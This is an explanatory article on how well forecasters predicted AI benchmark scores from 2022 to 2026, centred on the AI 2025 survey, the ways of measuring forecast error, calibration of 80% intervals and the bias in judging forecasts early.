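# How well forecasters predicted AI scores on reasoning and agent benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

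## What was forecast, by whom, and the record before reasoning models

Benchmark forecasting means predicting the best score any AI system will reach on a standard test by a set date. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 included several such questions, and its participants underestimated the progress AI systems would make. AI companies then began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since late 2024, researchers have repeated the exercise on much harder tests in research mathematics, software engineering, computer use and abstraction puzzles. Did forecasters keep underestimating progress once reasoning models arrived, become more accurate, or start to overestimate it?

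On the evidence so far, forecasters became more accurate, and their errors were no longer all in the same direction. The best test is the AI 2025 survey, in which several hundred people predicted scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of them (open-ended machine-learning problems and research mathematics), too low on two (cybersecurity and computer use) and too high on one (software engineering). A later panel of experts again forecast too low, this time on hard coding problems, so the earlier tendency to underestimate scores had weakened but not disappeared.

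### Terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The *baseline* for a forecast is the best score known, or shown to respondents, when they make it. *Resolution* means both the official settling of a question and the value at which the organisers settle it. The *median forecast* has half of the respondents' forecasts above it and half below, and it is the usual summary of a crowd because a few extreme answers barely move it. A forecast is an *underprediction* if it is lower than the score reached and an *overprediction* if it is higher.

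Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results of the AI 2025 survey with its organisers. For the software engineering benchmark, for example, they report a baseline of 55% when the survey opened, a median forecast of 88% and a resolution of 80.9%. The median forecast was an overprediction of about seven points, even though the score rose by almost 26 points.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. People had prompted ordinary models to write out their steps since early 2022, but according to *AI in 2025*, extensive training for better reasoning appeared only in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. Google and Anthropic soon followed with their own versions, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. The 2022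 forecasting tournament closed almost two years before o1-preview was released, and the AI 2025 survey opened less than three months after.

### What the benchmarks test

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems from across modern mathematics. An expert typically needs hours or days to solve one, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). An AI system must give an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a matrix, and the problem-writers aimed to keep the chance of guessing it below 1%.

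Two of the tests are close to the daily work of programmers and AI researchers. In SWE-bench Verified, the system receives the code of a Python project and a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and must edit the code to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task has tests that fail before the original programmers' repair and pass after it. "Verified" refers to a selection of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked for flaws. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR built, has seven open-ended tasks, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making code run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 on RE-Bench represents the starting code and 1 represents an expert's reference solution, so a system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

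LiveCodeBench Pro also tests coding, but its problems come from competitive programming, including olympiads and timed online contests. The system must write a program that solves a self-contained problem and passes a set of tests.

OSWorld tests a system on 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, such as updating a spreadsheet from screenshots of receipts. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them. Cybench has 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which security professionals find and exploit a weakness in a program to get a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team's time ranged from two minutes to about 25 hours, depending on the task. SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench, OSWorld and Cybench are *agentic benchmarks*, in which the system uses tools over many steps instead of only writing an answer.

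ARC-AGI is a family of abstraction puzzles. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. For years, AI systems found this much harder than people do. The background to Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) cites the organisers' claim that humans have collectively scored 100%.

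### The AI 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, AI researchers and commentators disagreed about whether progress was about to stall. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 to collect predictions for 2025. After filtering the data, Binksmith and colleagues had 421 respondents. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they already followed the subject.

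In the first five questions, forecasters predicted the best score by 31 December 2025 on each of five benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. The remaining questions covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Respondents could skip any question. Epoch AI counts 380 answers on RE-Bench, the most for any benchmark, and 345 on Cybench, the fewest. Besides a best estimate, respondents could give an *80% interval*, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Each benchmark question received between 127 and 149 valid intervals, so the survey's evidence of how uncertain people felt comes from fewer than two-fifths of those who answered.

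Respondents did not need to know the benchmarks beforehand, because AI Digest accompanied each question with a description of the tasks, how well humans did on them and the best AI result by the end of 2024. For OSWorld, it reported that the students had completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best AI system 24.5%. For RE-Bench, it gave the median expert's score with an eight-hour limit (0.66), the best of eight such expert runs (1.27) and estimates of what the human and AI attempts had cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading model on RE-Bench, had reached 0.61, but only by taking the best of 128 separate half-hour attempts at each task. The FrontierMath page had no human score, but reported that three winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had judged the problems exceptionally hard.

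The survey therefore tested how well respondents could forecast roughly a year ahead when given a sheet with the starting scores. This is easier than forecasting a score without that information, but respondents who trusted the sheet would carry any mistake on it into their forecasts.

The sheet also changed while the survey was running. On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, its second-generation reasoning model, and reported scores far above the old baselines on some of the tests. The organisers updated their reference figures in response. They raised the best known FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, with an asterisk because they had to guess how much o3's attempts had cost. People who answered in January therefore saw different baselines from those who answered in early December, though both groups were predicting the same results. AI Futures Project's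 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 respondents, of whom 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The later forecasts were generally higher, most clearly in mathematics.

### LEAP and the forecasting platforms

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines a *superforecaster* as someone who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who forecast very accurately on the public site Good Judgment Open.

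Anyone can answer questions on forecasting platforms. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a running "community prediction". On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of an outcome serves as its probability. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, for example, traders bet on which bracket the final score would fall into. Both sites carried copies of the AI 2025 questions, but the Metaculus copies had only three or four forecasters each in one check of the site.

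### The tournament of 2022

The belief that forecasters underestimate AI comes largely from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts make and debate forecasts in four stages over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

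Some of the 172 questions were about three benchmarks then in wide use. MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. Participants also estimated when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

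| Outcome reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These figures are probabilities, so they should be read differently from a gap between two scores. An expert who gave an outcome a 43.5% chance was hardly wrong when it happened. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is stronger evidence of error, as is the run of four results in which AI did better than either group had thought likely. The same general advance in language models lay behind all four results, so they should count for less than four independent misses. Even so, the superforecasters did clearly worse than the experts on these questions. But over the 38 questions that had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of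 hydrogen, the two groups had almost identical accuracy.

Forecasts on one older question were too high. In February 2022, Metaculus users began forecasting the best AI score on the hard subset of QuALITY by 1 January 2025, under a scoring rule that deducts marks for wrong answers. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) was 80.6 when the question closed. It resolved at 69.7, nearly eleven points lower and below even the forecast's lower quartile of 71.4. With 36 forecasters, this question cannot offset the tournament, but it shows that early forecasts were not always too low and that two exercises on the same set of passages could err in opposite directions.

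### Questions from 2024

Forecasters answered a few small questions on newer tests between the tournament and the AI 2025 survey, and these have since resolved. A Harvard AI safety student group wrote the main set, Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), which ran from March 2024 to 1 January 2025 with no prize money.

Four Metaculus questions from 2024 concerned the best scores on GPQA, GAIA, WebArena and SWE-bench. GPQA, the best known of these tests, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who have or are pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled outsiders get 34% after more than half an hour with full access to the web. GAIA consists of questions that a general assistant must answer by looking things up and using tools, and in WebArena the system carries out tasks on working copies of websites. The user romeodean posted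 the questions on these three tests: *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (2024), *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (2024) and *What will be the best score on the WebArena benchmark before 2025?* (2024). The fourth question, Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), concerned the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI later selected the Verified tasks.

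| Benchmark | Forecasters | Median at close | Resolved at | Resolved minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31 | 87.6 | 87.7 | +0.1 |
| SWE-bench (unassisted) | 25 | 30.9 | 29.4 | −1.5 |
| GAIA | 19 | 65.0 | 65.1 | +0.1 |
| WebArena | 13 | 58.3 | 57.1 | −1.2 |

These medians involved little forecasting, because they date from 31 December 2024, when the questions closed and anyone could look up the leading scores. Predicting the scores was harder in March. Vollmer, who posted the matching GPQA question on Manifold, noted that the best system on 15 March 2024, one built on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 59.5%. The record then rose by 28 points in nine and a half months, and the closing median of 87.6 does not show that anyone expected this in the spring. The same is true of SWE-bench, where OpenAI put the top score at 20% as late as 5 August.

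Manifold's yes-or-no markets from the same year mainly show how much a question's wording matters. *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* resolved no for 2024. The market used the full set of tasks, though its participants had discussed switching to another version. The best system had already scored 55% on SWE-bench Verified when the AI 2025 survey opened, so the same question about the Verified tasks would have resolved yes. In late November 2024, traders in *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* gave an 85% chance that a model would pass 74%, the experts' score after excluding their obvious mistakes. One participant objected that nobody seemed to have published results on the extended version of GPQA, and that the market might be impossible to resolve.

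Asking when a score will arrive is a better test of foresight, provided that people answer well in advance. In August 2024 a small Metaculus community began to forecast when a model would reach 75% on SWE-bench Verified. An earlier median, from nine forecasters, was 29 July 2025. The last median in Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), from eleven forecasters, was 2 August 2025. The question resolved to 12 June 2025, so the last median was about seven weeks too late. Some forecasters had evidently stopped paying attention, because the final community forecast still put a quarter of its weight on dates before 19 March 2025, although no model had reached 75% by then. Forecasts left unchanged for months are useful here because they were made well in advance.

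The companion question, on 90%, opened in September 2024, and its forecast erred in the opposite direction, by being too early. At one point the fifteen forecasters in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median of 7 January 2026. The AI 2025 survey resolved its own question at 80.9% for the end of 2025, so a model would have had to gain about nine points in a week to meet that date.

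A dozen or so forecasters per question is too few to support strong conclusions, and on the 2024 questions that drew more forecasters, the closing medians came too late to count as predictions. A usable record on the newer tests begins on 30 November 2024, with hundreds of forecasters and most of a year left to run.

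## How to tell whether a forecast was too low or too high

To grade a benchmark forecast, one reads the question, fixes the baseline, decides which score counts, computes the error, and considers how much a single outcome can show about the forecasters. Most disagreements about whether forecasters were right come from the wording of the question or the choice of starting and final scores. The AI 2025 survey is a good example because Epoch AI gives the three figures needed for every benchmark.

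| Benchmark | Baseline | Median forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

Each respondent gave a median forecast, the score they thought the best system was equally likely to exceed or fall below. The third column shows the median of these forecasts, as AI Futures Project explains.

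### The question and the baseline

The questions were about the best score any system would achieve, so a respondent who pictured a typical leading model would tend to answer too low. Respondents also had to notice the scale of RE-Bench. Epoch AI estimates that its ceiling is about 1.82, based on an average of estimates for the seven tasks. Some people forecast scores above that ceiling, and Epoch AI suspects they had not considered it.

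Whether a forecast was too high or too low depends only on the forecast and the final score. The baseline determines how much progress the forecaster was predicting, and it often helps to explain a miss. SWE-bench Verified has three possible baselines. The best score was 55% when the survey opened and 62% by the end of December. OpenAI also reported 71.7% for o3, which Epoch AI lists as the baseline after o3's announcement. Binksmith and colleagues do not count that figure, because o3 had five attempts at each task and OpenAI took the best. A forecast of 88% therefore meant a gain of 33, 26 or 16 points, depending on the baseline.

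The survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Cybench was also the benchmark with a known error in its baseline. The survey sheet gave the best score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured o1 at 45%, which the organisers did not know. The median respondent predicted 62%, a gain of 27 points. If respondents had expected the same gain from 45%, the median would have been 72% and the miss would have been 10 points, though we can't know whether they would have reasoned this way.

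### Which score counts

Under AI Digest's rules, which also appear in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, any AI system counts if it works under realistic conditions and has no unfair advantage over the people whose scores it is compared with. Whoever resolves a question under such a rule must decide how many attempts the system gets, how much it may cost, who may run the test and which version they must use.

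The number of attempts counted can change a score by more than any forecasting error in the table. In October 2025, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* from Epoch AI reported that the best single run solved 29% of FrontierMath, while 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by any model. The survey's median of 40% was therefore above the best single run at that point but below the share of problems solved at least once.

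AI Digest based the number of attempts allowed on what people get in the same situation. A system gets one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, because programmers fixing a real bug cannot check their work against hidden tests. It also gets one on FrontierMath and OSWorld. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* allows ten, because human teams in security competitions can usually submit several answers. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, about RE-Bench, counts the best of many attempts, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked.

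A cost limit stops a company from setting a record with computing power that no customer would pay for. Under AI Digest's rule, a system's computing may not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. For example, Binksmith and colleagues estimate that the best AI result on RE-Bench at the end of 2024 cost about $1,300, while a median expert's eight hours cost about $1,500 for a slightly higher score. The rule is harder to apply when a company does not publish its costs, as with o3 on FrontierMath.

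Scores also depend on who ran the test, because companies often give their own models more computing time and better supporting software than outside testers do. For o3 on FrontierMath, OpenAI reported about 25%, while the best result in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. The survey used OpenAI's figure as the later baseline and Epoch AI's measurements to resolve the question, so the true rise over 2025 was probably larger than the difference between the two figures. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* disagreed about whether a company's own result should count.

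A forecast question resolves to the best score anyone measured, so gaps in testing can only lower the resolution, which makes forecasts look higher relative to the outcome than they were. The RE-Bench resolution of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The median forecast was 1.1, which is nearly perfect against 1.13 but would have been an underprediction if an untested system had been tested and scored slightly higher.

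A test usually keeps its name when it is revised, so the version is easy to overlook. The OSWorld team changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI has since revised FrontierMath, which now has 295 problems in the three original tiers of difficulty and 43 harder ones in a fourth. AI Digest limited its Cybench question to the 40 tasks first published in August 2024, but Anthropic ran only 39 of them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who graded her own survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39, or 82%. Including the missing task would make the score either 80% or 82.5%, so the omission hardly matters. The RE-Bench result is less certain, because Gemini 3 Pro attempted only five of the seven tasks.

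A question's resolution can change after the deadline. Epoch AI first published an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. In the AI 2025 survey, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project decided how questions resolved. He also chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

### Three measures of the error

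The simplest measure is the error, which is the actual score minus the forecast, in percentage points. A positive error means the forecast was too low. The second measure, the gain ratio, is the actual gain over the baseline divided by the predicted gain. A ratio of 1 means the score rose as much as predicted, and a ratio of 2 means it rose twice as much.

The third measure of error is the log-odds of the resolution minus the log-odds of the forecast. If a system solves a share *p* of the tasks, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), the number of tasks it solves for each one it fails. A system that solves 80% has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

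| Benchmark | Error in points | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | +0.03 (own scale) | 1.06 | none |
| SWE-bench Verified | −7.1 | 0.78 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | +20 | 1.74 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | +12.6 | 1.35 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | +0.7 | 1.02 | +0.03 |

RE-Bench has no entry in the last column because its scores are not shares of tasks solved. Dividing the scores by Epoch AI's ceiling of 1.82 and treating the results as shares gives an error of about +0.07. The forecast was nearly exact however the error is measured.

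All three measures give the same direction for every error, as they must whenever the forecast is above the baseline, but the errors differ in size from one measure to another. The OSWorld and SWE-bench misses were in opposite directions. In points, the OSWorld miss was almost twice as large, while in log-odds the two were nearly equal in size.

A point is harder to gain near the top of a scale, so the 7.1-point miss on SWE-bench was about as large in odds as the 12.6-point miss on OSWorld. On SWE-bench, the median forecast of 88% implied odds of 7.3 and the result of 80.9% gave odds of 4.2, so the forecast odds were too high by a factor of 1.73. On OSWorld, the forecast of 60% implied odds of 1.5 and the result of 72.6% gave odds of 2.65, so the forecast odds were too low by a factor of 1.77. The natural logarithms of those factors are 0.55 and 0.57. The misses are also similar in size when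 measured by the share of tasks left unsolved. Forecasters expected 12% of SWE-bench tasks to remain unsolved, and 19.1% did, about 1.6 times as many. They expected 40% of OSWorld tasks to remain unsolved, about 1.5 times the actual 27.4%.

Log-odds suit benchmarks because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as the remaining tasks get harder. If the curve is logistic, equal steps of underlying progress add equal amounts to the log-odds anywhere on the curve. Some survey respondents also assumed an S-shaped curve, arguing that SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part and would be close to saturation within the year.

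This measure assumes that a score of 100% is attainable, but many benchmarks contain flawed tasks that no system can pass, which lowers the real ceiling. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. The error in log-odds grows from −0.55 to −0.78 if the ceiling is 95%, and to −1.60 if it is 90%, because a forecast of 88% then means solving almost every solvable task. The SWE-bench and OSWorld misses were therefore equally large only if SWE-bench Verified has almost no faulty tasks, but the SWE-bench forecast was too high in either case.

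The gain ratio has a different weakness in that it depends on the baseline. For the same SWE-bench forecast and result, the ratio is 0.78 with a baseline of 55% but 0.56 with o3's 71.7%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks a scenario of AI progress that the group published in April 2025. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but the best real score was 74.5%. The gain ratio is only 0.19, far below the survey's 0.78. In log-odds, the scenario's error is −0.66, not much worse than the survey's −0.55. Most of the difference in gain ratio comes from the scenario's shorter period and higher starting point.

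AI Futures Project uses a related measure, a "pace of progress" multiplier, in which 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. It puts overall progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, based on grouping the predictions by subject before averaging. Such averages depend on which subjects the forecasters chose. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

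### The larger miss on revenue

The same respondents did much worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the question resolved at $30.4 billion.

Revenue has no maximum, so log-odds do not apply, but dividing the outcome by the forecast gives a ratio of 1.9. The median respondent predicted that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey sheet's baseline of $4.7 billion, and it grew to 6.5 times. The gain ratio is 2.3, worse than on any benchmark.

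The median forecast was too low partly because the baseline was too low. The organisers reached $4.7 billion by adding OpenAI's figure for August 2024 ($3.6 billion), a projection for Anthropic ($1 billion) and a November figure for xAI ($0.1 billion). Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. If respondents had applied the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure, the median would have been about $22 billion, closer but still far too low. Epoch AI read the respondents' explanations and found that many expected revenue to double or triple each year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

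Respondents may also have misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of December's revenue times twelve, which would be much higher. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Cotra admits that she misread it, and her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for the year. She later decided that the mistake had probably made no difference, because she must have multiplied the baseline on the sheet, which was annualised. The misreading therefore explains little of the error, and most respondents did not expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

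Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world questions partly because they didn't have as much good data to extrapolate from. The revenue sheet fits that explanation, since it gave only a few scattered figures for three companies. The explanation also means that a good record of forecasting benchmarks does not carry over to forecasting AI revenue.

### What the 80% intervals show

We need the 80% intervals, not just the median forecast, to see how sure people were. Epoch AI counted how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

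| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Epoch AI corrected the score it used to resolve the OSWorld forecasts after publication and does not say whether it recounted the intervals, so the 85.8% may be based on the old score of 66.3%.

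Across the five benchmarks combined, about 81% of respondents' intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% they were aiming for. However, the data are not enough to conclude that they were well calibrated on benchmarks. On revenue, they were clearly overconfident.

A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's standard definition: of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, 30% occur in the long run. Similarly, four in five of a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome. Checking this requires many separate questions, but the survey asked many people only a few.

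Suppose all 130 people who gave an interval for Cybench had given 45% to 80%. The result was 82%, so the share of intervals containing it would have been 0%. If the best system had solved one task fewer, the share would have been 100%. Neither figure would show whether these people were generally overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one interval in five. The actual share was 70% only because respondents disagreed with each other and gave intervals of different widths.

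Hundreds of people answered the survey, but they all faced the same outcome on each question, so it contains only five tests of how well this crowd forecasts benchmarks. Those five tests are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated across models, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. Binksmith and colleagues also found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to give high forecasts on most of the others. A single surprise, such as a better method of training reasoning models, could push all five errors in the same direction.

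If each pair among *n* results has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. Nobody has measured the correlation between the survey's errors, but if it were 0.5, the average across the five benchmarks would be only as reliable as the average of about 1.7 independent results.

Even without that discount, the evidence of a general bias is weak. Four of the five errors were positive, meaning the median was too low, but two of those were close to zero. Five fair coin flips would give at least four heads 19% of the time. The mean error in log-odds across the four benchmarks scored in percentages is +0.27, a modest underprediction, but it falls to +0.02 without Cybench, which had a faulty baseline.

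### Why early verdicts favour "too low"

The survey questions were also all about the best score so far, which can only go up. A forecast is therefore known to be too low as soon as a system beats it, even before the deadline. But a forecast above the best score so far can't be called too high until the deadline has passed, because a system could still reach it in the last week.

Counting only settled questions can make forecasts look too low, because a score can pass its forecast at any time during the year, but a shortfall is only certain at the end. Suppose a forecaster gives perfect medians for a hundred unrelated questions about the best score by the end of the year, so that half the scores will finish above the forecast and half below. By the end of June, perhaps fifteen scores have already passed their forecasts. Someone who counts only the settled questions finds fifteen underpredictions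 and concludes that the forecaster badly underestimates AI, although by the end of December fifty scores will have finished above their forecasts and fifty below.

Lehmann calls this the surprisingly-early bias and demonstrates it with a simulation. He generated 100,000 events that could happen at any time and gave each a deadline. His simulated forecaster gave the exact probability that each event would happen before its deadline. Lehmann then graded the forecasts at ten points in time, using only the outcomes known by then. The forecasts seemed too low at every point but the last, and the error disappeared once all the deadlines had passed.

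He found the same effect in real data from Metaculus. In August 2024 he collected every yes-or-no question that the site had resolved, with 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events. Thirty-five of the events had deadlines still in the future and were in the data only because they had already happened. Including these 35, fewer than 2% of the total, raised the rate at which events occurred by about 1.5 percentage points among events given the same forecast probability. The share of early results can be much higher in a young field like benchmark forecasting, where many questions are still open.

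*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how strong the effect can be with few questions. Of 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. The post notes the problem and suggests looking instead at all 41 questions and asking how many forecasters had expected to resolve by then. Forecasters had given four of the questions a 25% to 50% chance of resolving by then, and one had. That is about what one would expect from accurate forecasts, whereas the six early resolutions out of seven seem to show that forecasters expected events too late.

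Some results of the AI 2025 survey were clear before the year ended. When Binksmith and colleagues reviewed the forecasts in May 2025, two of the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had already resolved yes, but none could resolve no until the end of the year. While the survey was still open, o3's reported 24% on FrontierMath had passed the median of the forecasts made before its announcement. The median was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and nobody could confirm that until 31 December. A stall in scores before the deadline doesn't show that a forecast was too high. Early in 2025 a Manifold trader pointed out that the record on SWE-bench Verified had not moved for more than two months, but by the end of the year it had risen to 80.9%.

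An early verdict on a single forecast can still be correct. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. By early March, she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. She may well be right, but it would be a mistake to collect such cases, from her predictions or from LEAP's, and treat them as a fair sample of how forecasters did.

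Lehmann recommends leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if its answer is already known. This discards information, but timing no longer biases what remains. All five benchmark questions in the survey qualify because their deadlines were fixed in advance and have passed, though questions about the end of 2026 do not qualify yet. Lehmann thinks it is even better to ask forecasters how probable an event is in each period instead of only by a final date. For a benchmark, that would mean asking for the best score at the end of each quarter, so that a forecast could turn out too high or too low as early as the end of March.

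## Research mathematics: FrontierMath

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI runs the test on 290 unpublished problems, so the forecast missed by about two problems. The overall median was accurate partly by luck, because the median was far too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and too high among those who answered afterwards.

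### Before and after o3

People who answered in the first three weeks had little reason to expect a high score. The survey sheet listed the record as 2%, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each reached in a single trial. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had scored 1%. According to the sheet, o1-preview would probably improve with more trials, because it had solved a few of the problems more reliably than other models. But the sheet also quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that in the near term almost the only way to solve such problems without an expert in the area would be to have a graduate student work with an AI system and algebra software.

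On 20 December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was "around 30%" below the final score of 40.7%, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. These gaps must be in percentage points, so the two medians were about 11% and 51%. If the first gap were relative, the earlier median would be about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3's 24% was already above that group's median.

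The earlier group's error was about +1.7 in log-odds, much larger than the survey's error on any benchmark as a whole; the pooled forecast on Cybench was off by +1.03. These respondents did expect substantial progress, since 11% would have been more than five times the record. They were forecasting thirteen months ahead, but OpenAI reported a score above their median within three weeks. The later group's error was about −0.4 in log-odds, somewhat smaller in size than the overprediction on SWE-bench Verified.

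The pooled median was 40% because of how many people were in each group. About a third of the respondents whom AI Futures Project later ranked had forecast before the announcement, and two-thirds after it. Suppose the split was the same on FrontierMath and nine in ten of the earlier group forecast less than 40%. Those people would make up 30% of all respondents, so another 20% would have to come from the later group for half of all forecasts to fall below 40%. That is three in ten of the later group, so the other seven in ten would have forecast more than 40%.

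The survey's median would have been about 11% if it had closed on 19 December, making FrontierMath its worst miss, and about 51% if it had opened two days later. The actual median of 40% is therefore a poor guide to what people expected at either time. Different people answered before and after the o3 announcement, which may explain some of the gap. But a 40-point difference is hard to explain without o3, especially since the two groups differed most on the benchmark where o3 had improved most.

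### What o3 scored

The later group started from a disputed score for o3. At least five scores were in circulation, and they varied with who measured them and how much computing they allowed.

| o3's score on FrontierMath | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| about 8% | The dark part of the bar in OpenAI's chart, probably one attempt per problem |
| 16% | The survey organisers' first estimate of what counted under their cost rule |
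| 18.7% | The best result in Epoch AI's own tests |
| 24% | The organisers' revised estimate |
| 25.2% | OpenAI's full reported score |

The 25.2% was the record to beat in Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*. The AI 2025 survey's organisers could not simply adopt it, because they had to apply a cost limit and did not know what OpenAI had spent. Eric Neyman, a Manifold trader, asked how the Manifold question would resolve if the year ended then, and guessed 5% to 10%.

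The organisers answered with an estimate in three steps:

1. They guessed what o3 had cost at two levels of performance: $20 a problem for a score of 8%, and $10,000 a problem for 25%.
2. They guessed what people would cost at the same levels. A graduate student might need four hours, or $200, for a problem at the easy end, and about three days, or $1,000, for one a quarter of the way up the range of difficulty.
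3. They drew a line through each pair of points, with cost on a logarithmic scale, and looked for the score at which the two lines crossed. To the left of that point o3 was cheaper than a person, and to the right it was more expensive.

The lines crossed at about $450 a problem and a score of roughly 16%. The organisers then decided that they had probably misread an Epoch AI employee's remark about o3's costs, mistaking a total for a price per problem. With o3's costs revised to $7 and $1,200, the lines crossed at about $900 and 24%. Respondents saw this revised figure, marked with an asterisk, from late December. The change in assumed costs raised the baseline by eight points, more than ten times the final error of the pooled forecast.

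The earlier group's median forecast of 11% was below all of these figures except the first. If o3 had been credited with only 8%, its score at announcement would not have exceeded that forecast, but the final result would still have exceeded it by 30 points.

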